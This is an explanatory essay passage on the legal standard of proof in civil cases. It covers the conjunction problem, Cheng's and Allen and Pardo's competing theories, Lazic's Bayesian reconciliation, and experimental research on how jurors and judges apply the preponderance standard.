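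The plaintiff wins because her story is more probable than any of the others. If the elements are independent, she wins whenever each of them is more than 50% likely. Changing any element from true to false replaces its probability with a smaller one, so every other story is less probable than hers. The legal scholar Charles Nesson had noticed in 1985 that 0.36 was the highest of the four figures, but he did not replace the threshold.

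The obvious objection is that the plaintiff's claim is still 64% likely to be false. The defendant should win in three of the four situations, whichever of them is real. The plaintiff wins only because Cheng splits the defence into three stories. As the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, Urbaniak objects that Cheng never compares the plaintiff's story with "one or both of these things did not happen", which is more likely, by 0.64 to 0.36.

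The effect becomes extreme when a claim has many elements. If a claim has ten independent elements, each 51% likely, then the story in which all ten are true is more probable than any one of the 1,023 other combinations of true and false elements. The plaintiff would win even though her claim has a probability of about 0.1%.

Cheng limits how broad a story may be by letting a party combine possibilities within a legal element, but not across elements. The driver can say "I was driving carefully", which covers every speed up to the limit, without claiming that he was doing exactly 39 miles per hour. But he cannot say "either I was not speeding or her neck was already injured". A plaintiff who sues for both breach of contract and negligence also cannot argue that she should recover something because at least one of the claims is probably good.

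This makes the verdict depend on how the law happens to divide a claim. Suppose a legislature replaced the two elements with one, "injury caused by speeding". The driver could then deny that single element by saying that his speeding did not injure her, which is 64% likely to be true. The motorist would lose on the same evidence that had won her the case.

Stefaniak and Urbaniak note another weakness in the calculation, which assumes that the elements are independent. Suppose the motorist has a kind of injury that slow collisions cause more often than fast ones. Speeding and causation could each be 60% likely while the probability of both is 25%. Speeding without causation would then be 35% likely, as would causation without speeding. Each element is more likely true than not, but the plaintiff's story is less likely than two of its rivals, so the conjunction problem returns.

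Cheng thinks his own rule, comparing stories in isolation, is almost certainly not the best way to maximise social welfare, and is right only if a trial is supposed to arrive at a single account of the truth. For fairness, he also starts the two stories at even odds, which means ignoring how common each kind of event is.

Cheng illustrates this with accidents that would rarely happen without negligence, as in the English case *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), where a barrel fell on the plaintiff. If carelessness is rare enough, such an accident is still more likely to have an innocent cause, but a court that started from even odds would find for the plaintiff. He presents his rule mainly as a description of what courts do, and he accepts that following it makes them less accurate.

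### Relative plausibility

Ronald Allen proposed in 1986 that civil courts should compare two fully specified cases. He and Michael Pardo have since developed this into the theory of relative plausibility, which does not use probabilities. In their theory, the parties offer explanations of the evidence and the disputed events, and the fact-finder decides which is better. Jurors may also construct their own explanation. The theory draws on psychologists' "story model", in which jurors make sense of evidence by turning it into a narrative.

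An explanation is better, other things being equal, if it:

- is consistent and hangs together;
- accounts for more of the evidence and leaves fewer gaps;
- fits what people already know about the world;
- is simpler and needs fewer unlikely assumptions.

Suppose long skid marks lead up to the place where the driver hit the motorist, and her medical records mention no neck trouble before the crash. Her account explains both facts. His is true only if another car left the marks and she never told a doctor about an old injury. A juror can see, without using any numbers, that her account is better.

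On Pardo's account, each standard of proof becomes a threshold that a party's explanation must meet. The preponderance standard requires the better explanation, or the best if there are more than two. Clear and convincing evidence requires more, so a narrow advantage would not be enough. In a criminal trial, a plausible innocent explanation can create a reasonable doubt even if the prosecution's explanation is better.

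The conjunction problem seems to disappear because both sides tell a story with several parts. The motorist says that the driver was speeding and caused the injury, while the driver says that he was driving carefully and the injury was an old one. Each added detail makes an account less probable, so neither side is at a special disadvantage. But this depends on holding the driver to one account. If he may argue that he was not speeding and that, even if he was, he did not cause the injury, the jury has to consider all three ways he could win, and the difficulty is the same as Cheng's.

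### Is this what American courts do?

Allen and Pardo say their theory describes American practice. Pardo's evidence is partly the structure of a trial, where the parties decide what to dispute, what evidence to call and what version of events to put forward. He also relies on judges' rulings on whether there is enough evidence for a case to go to a jury. In these rulings, judges discuss whether the evidence is consistent with each explanation, whether important parts of an explanation lack evidence, and whether there are plausible alternatives. They also consider how well an explanation fits background knowledge and what would have been different if it were false.

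These rulings are good evidence that judges think about explanations, but they are not evidence against the threshold reading. A defender of that reading would also expect judges to discuss these matters, because a claim is less probable if it conflicts with the evidence or needs an unlikely assumption. The skid marks, for example, favour the motorist whether the court compares explanations or applies a probability threshold.

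A case in which the plaintiff's explanation is better than the defendant's but probably false would distinguish the theories. The wording of jury instructions gives the comparative theory only modest support, since few jurisdictions in Schwartz and Sober's survey expressly tell jurors to compare the two cases. Callen (2018) notes in *Spotting a Preponderance of the Evidence in the Wild* that Pardo and Allen themselves accepted an instruction telling jurors they must be persuaded that a claim is "more probably true than not true", which does not sound like a comparison between the parties' explanations.

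Callen, writing about an early version of the theory, also cites two US Supreme Court decisions, *Celotex* (1986) and *Reeves* (2000). Under these, a judge can rule against a party for lack of evidence without considering the other side's evidence or explanations. A party that loses this way has failed to meet some minimum, so the standard is not purely comparative. This holds even if, as a supporter could answer, the party lost because an explanation with no evidence for its central part is a bad one.

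### The best of several poor explanations

In *The Popi M* (also called *Rhesa Shipping v Edmunds*), the English case of the sunken ship, the owners blamed a submarine and the insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge preferred the owners' account, though it was improbable, because the insurers' account left the wear and tear unexplained. The House of Lords held that he did not have to choose either account.

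To illustrate his ranking with numbers, suppose a submarine was 5% likely, unexplained wear and tear 4%, and all other causes together 91%. The owners' submarine account was then more likely than wear and tear, by 5 to 4. On a simple comparison of the two accounts, the owners should have won, although their claim was 95% likely to be false.

The English decision shows why a legal system might not want to settle a case by comparison alone, though it doesn't show that Pardo is wrong about American law, which is what he is describing. Both Cheng and the critics of relative plausibility recognise the difficulty. Cheng writes in a footnote that when both sides' stories are ridiculous or unlikely, the defendant will win whatever the ratio between them. Callen holds that the plaintiff needs a better explanation to win, but that having one isn't always enough, because jurors should also consider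 whether the evidence is adequate. He cites research on problem-solving, in which successful decision-makers check whether they know enough and, if they don't, look for more information or fall back on a default, which in a civil trial is the burden of proof.

If a court adds a minimum and requires an explanation to be more than 50% likely, it no longer needs to compare explanations, because one that likely always beats its rivals. If the minimum is lower, say 20%, it rules out the submarine, but the motorist still wins with a claim that is 36% likely. Allen and Pardo would not want to express the minimum as a percentage, but even an unquantified minimum, such as "reasonably plausible", has to be either stricter or laxer than "more likely than not".

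Another solution is to let jurors count "something nobody has thought of" as an explanation. The computer scientist John Josephson, whom Callen cites, argues that anyone inferring the best explanation should always consider whether the evidence is false or just noise and whether a better explanation has yet to turn up, even if nobody has mentioned these possibilities. This is sensible advice, and the shipowners would have lost if it had been followed. However, "something else happened" covers every way in which the owners' account could be false, so a juror who compares the submarine explanation with it is applying the threshold reading.

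### What if the defendant has no story?

A defendant may not know what happened. The insurers of the *Popi M* were not on board, and a driver may have no memory of a crash. Such a defendant can still show that the plaintiff's witnesses are unreliable, and the burden of proof is supposed to protect him if the plaintiff fails to persuade the court. Kevin Clermont has objected that requiring defendants to present a competing account departs from current law.

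Cheng answers that if the defendant offers no story, the jury will supply the best one it can construct for him. This makes the rule less harsh, but it makes his chances depend on how inventive the jurors are. Pardo says that jurors may construct their own explanations but don't have to. Two defendants with equally good cases could therefore get different verdicts because only one jury thought of an innocent explanation.

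A party could also gain by being vague. "He was speeding" is at least as probable as "he was speeding because he was late for work", since the first is true whenever the second is. A lawyer who only had to tell the more probable story would keep hers short and try to commit her opponent to details. But the longer statement explains more. If jurors instead prefer whatever explains most, a lawyer could make a case look stronger by adding details that make it less likely to be true.

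This shows that "plausible" is ambiguous. If a more plausible account is just a more probable one, relative plausibility is a theory about which probabilities to compare. If plausibility is something else, a court might have to find for the party whose account it considers less probable, and the theory's defenders need to explain why that would be right. Several critics, including Schwartz and Sober, say that Allen and Pardo leave the relationship between plausibility and probability unclear.

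The criteria can also conflict, as Susan Haack's three dimensions of warrant can. Suppose a camera filmed the driver at a normal speed ten seconds before the crash. The motorist can still explain the skid marks, but only by assuming that the driver suddenly accelerated. Her account now covers more of the evidence, while his needs less of a coincidence at the start. Jurors have to decide how much each advantage counts without help from the list of criteria.

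### Lazic's proposed peace

Lazic argues that the dispute is a mistake because the two theories answer different questions. He borrows a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr between the task a system performs and the method it uses. If a machine receives the numbers 5, 6, 1, 8 and 3 and returns 1, 3, 5, 6 and 8, its task is sorting. It might sort by repeatedly swapping neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order, or by some other method, so showing that it doesn't swap neighbours would not show that it doesn't sort.

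On Lazic's view, relative plausibility describes the court's task of comparing explanations, and probability provides a method for doing it. He uses Cox's theorem to argue that any consistent way of assigning degrees of plausibility must follow the rules of probability. The relative plausibility of two accounts is then their posterior odds. He also suggests how to translate Allen and Pardo's criteria into probabilistic terms.

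| What makes an explanation better | How Lazic would represent it |
|---|---|
| It fits background knowledge | Calculate the probability of the evidence in the light of that knowledge |
| Its parts and the evidence fit together | Assess related items of evidence jointly |
| It is simple | Apply a penalty to the more complicated account |
| It leaves no gaps in the evidence | Raise the likelihood ratio to a power below 1 if there are gaps |

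The translations of background knowledge and coherence are standard and work well. The one for simplicity is less convincing. Lazic imagines a murder that the prosecution blames on one person and the defence on six unconnected people. If the evidence fits both accounts equally well, he would penalise the defence's account by a factor he suggests should be at least 15, because six people form 15 pairs. But the number of pairs does not measure how unlikely six strangers are to commit a murder together. The prior odds can already include that improbability, so a court that used both would count it twice.

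The adjustment for missing evidence has a different problem: it could never change the result of a civil case if the court starts from even odds, as Lazic often recommends. The cyclist's evidence had a likelihood ratio of 6. If the court raised this ratio to the power of one half because nobody had checked the street's camera, it would fall to about 2.4, and the probability of her claim would fall from 86% to 71%. However large the gap in the evidence, a ratio above 1 stays above 1, so the probability stays above 50%. The reduced figure is also no longer the likelihood ratio in Bayes' theorem, so Cox's theorem does not support this step.

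Allen and Pardo had already answered similar proposals in a 2019 rejoinder to their critics, where they wrote that relative plausibility covers the whole process of proof, including how lawyers gather evidence, how trials work and how judges supervise juries. Lazic quotes this and says he is mostly concerned with the final decision. His argument could therefore be right about verdicts without affecting much of their theory. It also can't refute their account of how jurors think, because he is proposing how people ought to reason.

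Their best-known complaint is that the numbers are "literally just made up by the decision maker". Lazic replies that people can ride a bicycle without being able to state the physics, so jurors who cannot give a likelihood ratio may still be reasoning in a way probability describes. The comparison only partly holds, because a physicist can test the theory by measuring the forces on a bicycle, but nobody can check whether a juror's 60% should have been 50%.

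Allen had also insisted in 1997 that the comparison does not involve "cardinal" (numerical) probabilities. A juror may be able to say which of two accounts is better without knowing how much better. This is a stronger reply, because posterior odds and Cox's theorem both need more than a ranking. But it matters less than it seems for the preponderance standard, because Lazic's version requires only that the odds be above 1, and a ranking is enough to show that.

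In 2007 Pardo and Allen also argued that Bayes' theorem itself depends on explanations, a point Callen considers telling. To judge how probable the skid marks are if the driver was not speeding, a juror has to think of other ways they could have got there. Lazic can accept this point, which suggests that each approach depends on the other, since explanations supply the probabilities and the rules of probability help to expose inconsistencies between them.

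Calling one theory a task and the other a method still leaves open which comparison a court should make. Lazic's odds compare only the two sides' explanations. For two elements that are each 70% likely, he multiplies the odds, (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.7 / 0.3), to get about 5.4 in the plaintiff's favour. That is the ratio of "both are true" (49%) to "both are false" (9%). It leaves out the 42% chance that exactly one is true, in which case the plaintiff should also lose. Her odds against everything that would defeat her claim are 49 to 51. The illustrative figures for the *Popi M* give the shipowners odds of 5 to 4 against the insurers' account and 5 to 95 against all the alternatives. Both are posterior odds, but only the odds against all the alternatives explain why the owners lost.

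## How do jurors and judges apply the standard?

Relative plausibility is partly a theory of what jurors do, and psychologists can test such theories. They have asked people what probability the preponderance standard requires, varied the instructions given to mock jurors, and changed the order of the evidence to see whether the verdict changes.

### What number do people have in mind?

Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, asked American judges, people on jury duty in Illinois, and sociology students how probable a claim must be to meet the standard. McCauliff asked federal judges a similar question in 1981. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) compares those results with the answers of 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, who attended training conferences between 2007 and 2012.

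| Who answered | Average for preponderance | Average for beyond reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, Simon and Mahan | 61% | 89% |
| Jurors, Simon and Mahan | 77% | 79% |
| Students, Simon and Mahan | 76% | 89% |
| Federal judges, McCauliff | 56% | 90% |
| Judges, 2007–2012 | 54% | 90% |

The judges' averages are above 50% partly because of the scale the researchers used. Simon and Mahan's scale ran from 0 to 10 in half points, so a judge who thought the standard meant 51% had to choose between 5 and 5.5. Of the 334 judges who answered, 184 chose 5.5. But 145 chose a higher number, and ten of those chose 10, which would require certainty.

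Jurors' answers were much further from one half. Only ten of the 69 chose 5.5 or less, while 22 chose 9 or more. The judges did not expect this, and when Simon and Mahan asked them what a jury would require, they guessed 6.2 on average.

Jurors who required 75% would reject many claims that are probably true. In the cost formula, 75% is the right threshold for someone who thinks wrongly making a defendant pay is three times as bad as wrongly denying a plaintiff compensation. *The Jury and the Risk of Nonpersuasion* treats the gap between judges and jurors as important because it affects how much the rule disadvantages plaintiffs.

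Simon and Mahan concluded that jurors hardly distinguished the civil standard from the criminal one. The averages support this, but a few jurors who gave very low figures for reasonable doubt pulled the criminal average down. The median juror required a probability of about 75% in a civil case and 86% in a criminal one.

The jurors and students had also just listened to a recorded homicide trial and deliberated on it, while the judges only answered a postal questionnaire. The criminal case may have made the jurors and students stricter. People may also adjust the standard to fit a verdict they have already reached. Lavie, Ganor and Feldman tested this possibility in two experiments in *Adjusting Legal Standards*. Most of Simon and Mahan's jurors had just voted to acquit, so if people do adjust the standard this way, those jurors would tend to report a high one. According to Vanderbilt University's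 *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains*, it is still unclear how laypeople interpret and apply the preponderance standard.

### Does the wording change verdicts?

In 1985 Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton compared verbal and numerical definitions of the three American standards of proof. They gave some mock jurors a legal definition and others a figure, such as 51%, 71% or 91%. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* reports that changing the legal definition had no effect on verdicts, but a higher figure led to fewer verdicts against the defendant. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a review of this research, adds that definitions combining legal language with a figure also worked as intended.

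If the verbal definitions have no effect, plaintiffs in ordinary civil cases may have to prove as much as plaintiffs who must provide clear and convincing evidence. Defining the standards as percentages could lead jurors to apply them differently even if nobody calculates a probability, since 91% sounds stricter than 51%.

Other experiments suggest that the wording of instructions can affect verdicts. In 1976 Norbert Kerr and colleagues gave 645 students different definitions of reasonable doubt. Those who read that it meant essentially any doubt were the least likely to convict. The published version of Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner's *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?* tested American model instructions and found more convictions under the preponderance instruction than under the reasonable doubt instruction, as the law intends. However, participants gave inappropriate figures for the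 probabilities that the two standards require. Jurors may therefore demand stronger evidence under a stricter standard without being able to say what probability it requires. These experiments used different cases and participants from Kagehiro and Stanton's, so it is hard to tell why the results differ.

Stating the standard as a number does not guarantee the right verdict either. Lariviere (2015), in *Mock jurors made mistakes assigning liability*, found that people set aside the Canadian civil standard even when both the standard, "at least 51% likely", and the evidence were clear and precise. Wells similarly found that people can accept a probability of 80% and still refuse to hold a bus company liable.

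Asking jurors for a probability might also make them more cautious. In Simon and Mahan's experiment, 51% of the jurors who gave a verdict before a probability voted guilty before deliberating, compared with 38% of those who gave the probability first. For students, the figures were 20% and 9%. Each group had only 32 to 44 people, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Simon and Mahan suggested testing whether the same thing happens in civil cases, where it would favour defendants.

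### Do jurors add up the evidence?

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed the story model in the 1980s. In their account, jurors turn the evidence into a story instead of keeping a running total of it, and they add motives and causes that no witness mentioned. They then learn from the judge which verdicts are available and choose the one that best fits the story. Hastie and Pennington (1996) explain in *The O.J. Simpson Stories* that jurors trust a story more if it is coherent and accounts for more of the evidence, and less if another coherent story also fits.

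Pennington and Hastie's best-known experiment used a real homicide case in which the defendant claimed self-defence. OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) describes how they reduced the trial to 119 statements and varied only the order. They presented each side's evidence either in the order of that side's story or witness by witness, roughly as at the trial. When only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, 78% of participants voted guilty, compared with 31% when only the defence's was. The participants were 130 students in four groups, according to Get Revising's *What was the aim of Pennington and Hastie's study?*, a set of revision cards.

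If the participants had given each statement a fixed log-weight and added the weights, the order would have made no difference. Some may have overlooked evidence that arrived in scattered pieces, but that would still mean the weight they gave it depended on how it was presented. In a related experiment, participants took a surprise memory test after giving their verdicts. Those who had voted guilty remembered more of the prosecution's story and also "remembered" statements that the story implied but nobody had made.

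Researchers have studied civil cases less. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) describes a study in which twenty students thought aloud while deciding whether a company should pay punitive damages, which punish malicious or reckless conduct. Fifteen relied mainly on a story, three relied mainly on the legal elements, and two fitted none of the expected categories. Nobody relied mainly on a list of arguments for and against, the method most like using a pair of scales. Students who found against a company often attributed its conduct to greed.

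Only one of the twenty fully considered every legal element in the instructions. The conjunction problem assumes that jurors judge each element and then either multiply the probabilities or fail to do so. A juror who forgets an element avoids that choice, but may find for a plaintiff who has not proved her case.

Stories may also affect how a defendant should argue. *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (Hastie, 1999) reports experiments in which 48% to 54% of mock jurors convicted when the defence told a weak story, compared with 42% to 45% when it told none. The difference was not statistically reliable. If it is real, one explanation is that a juror could reasonably infer from a weak story that the defendant has no better one, even though weak evidence for the defence would otherwise be expected to help a little.

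In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington accept that formulas which weight and add the evidence can describe jurors' overall judgement, while the story model describes the thinking behind it. Hastie adds that averaging formulas have so far predicted jurors' decisions better than Bayes' theorem has. An average can fall when supporting evidence is added. For example, adding an item worth 3 decibans to one worth 9 raises the total to 12 but lowers the average to 6.

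Judges may reason in a similar way. Hastie and Pennington watched four trial judges decide two of the cases the researchers had given to mock jurors. The judges also seemed to build stories, but from the start they looked for facts relevant to the likely verdicts, and they spent more time than jurors on whether witnesses were credible. They then often compared their story with cases they had decided before. Four judges are too few to support a general conclusion.

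### When the verdict changes the evidence

Evidence influences a juror's verdict, but the emerging verdict can also influence how the juror sees the evidence. Law professor Dan Simon (not the Simon of the 1971 survey) calls this coherence-based reasoning in *A Third View of the Black Box* (2004). *The Coherence Effect*, by Simon, Stenstrom and Read, describes how whatever supports the emerging conclusion comes to seem stronger, while whatever supports the losing option comes to seem weaker.

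Suppose two jurors in the cyclist's case start with the same likelihood ratios, but one begins to favour the cyclist and the other the driver. Each then revises the ratios slightly to fit the side they favour.

| Evidence | Original ratio | Juror who favours the cyclist | Juror who favours the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander's testimony | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Silent crash sensor | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
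| Scrape on the van | 2 | 3 | 1.2 |
| All three | 6 | 18 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the claim, from even odds | 86% | 95% | 47% |

The first juror finds for the cyclist and the second finds against, although they heard the same evidence and at first agreed about its strength. If either juror wrote down the final ratios, the multiplication would be correct, and Good's consistency checks might not reveal a problem.

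If the bystander convinces a juror that the van hit the cyclist, the juror should also think it more likely that the sensor missed a knock. But the juror should not give the sensor less weight for that reason. Its ratio of 1/3 already allows for missed knocks, so reducing its weight further would count the bystander's testimony twice. The ratio should change only if the juror learns something new about the sensor or if the two items of evidence are not independent.

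Engel and Glöckner (2008), in *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?*, looked for such shifts in three experiments, using people's own reports and subtler measures. They found that people unconsciously modified the evidence to fit the interpretation they favoured. In the published version, however, the instructions still worked despite these shifts, and people could still convict less often under the stricter standard.

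In the same research, even very large changes in the probabilities stated in the evidence did not affect the conviction rate when the other facts stayed the same. This is a more direct problem for methods that rely on likelihood ratios. If the stated chance of a coincidental match drops from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the evidence gains 20 decibans, but a juror who only registers that there was a match may give it the same weight in both cases. Glöckner and Engel recommend presenting probabilities in ways that make them easier to evaluate.

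Coherence-based reasoning can also make the threshold matter less. If jurors tend to end up confident in one side, few will finish with a probability between 50% and 75%, so a juror who misreads the standard will often reach the same verdict. But if that confidence came from inflating the evidence, the juror could find even a demanding standard satisfied in a close case.

Temple Law's *Brain Lessons* describes a 2020 study in which Engel, Timme and Glöckner varied the order of the evidence. People who heard the incriminating evidence first leaned towards guilt early on, but the effect did not last, so the side that speaks first does not necessarily win. Pennington and Hastie's experiment instead varied how easily people could follow each side's story.

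### What can mock trials show?

Most of these experiments used volunteers, many of them students, who decided a short case with no consequences. The recording that Simon and Mahan played lasted about forty minutes, whereas a real trial can last for days and include cross-examination. Researchers can control what mock jurors hear, so differences between groups are good evidence of what affected the verdict, but the percentages may not apply to real trials.

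Many experiments also leave out deliberation, which can change the result. Among Simon and Mahan's jurors who gave a verdict first, the share voting guilty fell from 51% before deliberation to 32% afterwards. In *Jury decision making and the Story Model*, Reardon showed people a videotaped trial and had them deliberate for about thirty minutes. The effect of story order depended on how they deliberated and which sample they came from.

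Judges may differ from students too. In *Judicial Decision-Making*, Engel asks whether findings from students apply to people who decide on behalf of others and work under procedural rules. *Jury Decision Making*, a research review, concludes that juries generally weigh the evidence well and that their occasional errors follow psychological patterns found in everyone.

Even perfect experiments could not settle what the standard should be. If most jurors think preponderance means 75%, courts could explain the phrase better or decide that 75% is fairer. Simon and Mahan's survey can't show which is right, because they asked what the standard required, not how bad it is to wrongly find for the plaintiff or for the defendant.

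Likewise, the story model supports Allen and Pardo's claim that fact-finders think in terms of explanations, but it does not show that a court should find for the better explanation when it is probably false. The order experiment also describes only how people reason, and a defendant should not lose because of the order in which his witnesses testified. Legal probabilists can similarly accept that jurors do not use Bayes' theorem, since people can fail to follow a correct rule of reasoning.

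The experiments matter more when someone proposes a method for real juries, because jurors have to be able to follow it. Kagehiro and Stanton's results suggest that jurors can use a numerical standard of proof, but Glöckner and Engel's suggest that they have much more trouble using numbers in the evidence. Telling a jury to look for "more than 50%" would therefore probably be easier than teaching it to multiply likelihood ratios.
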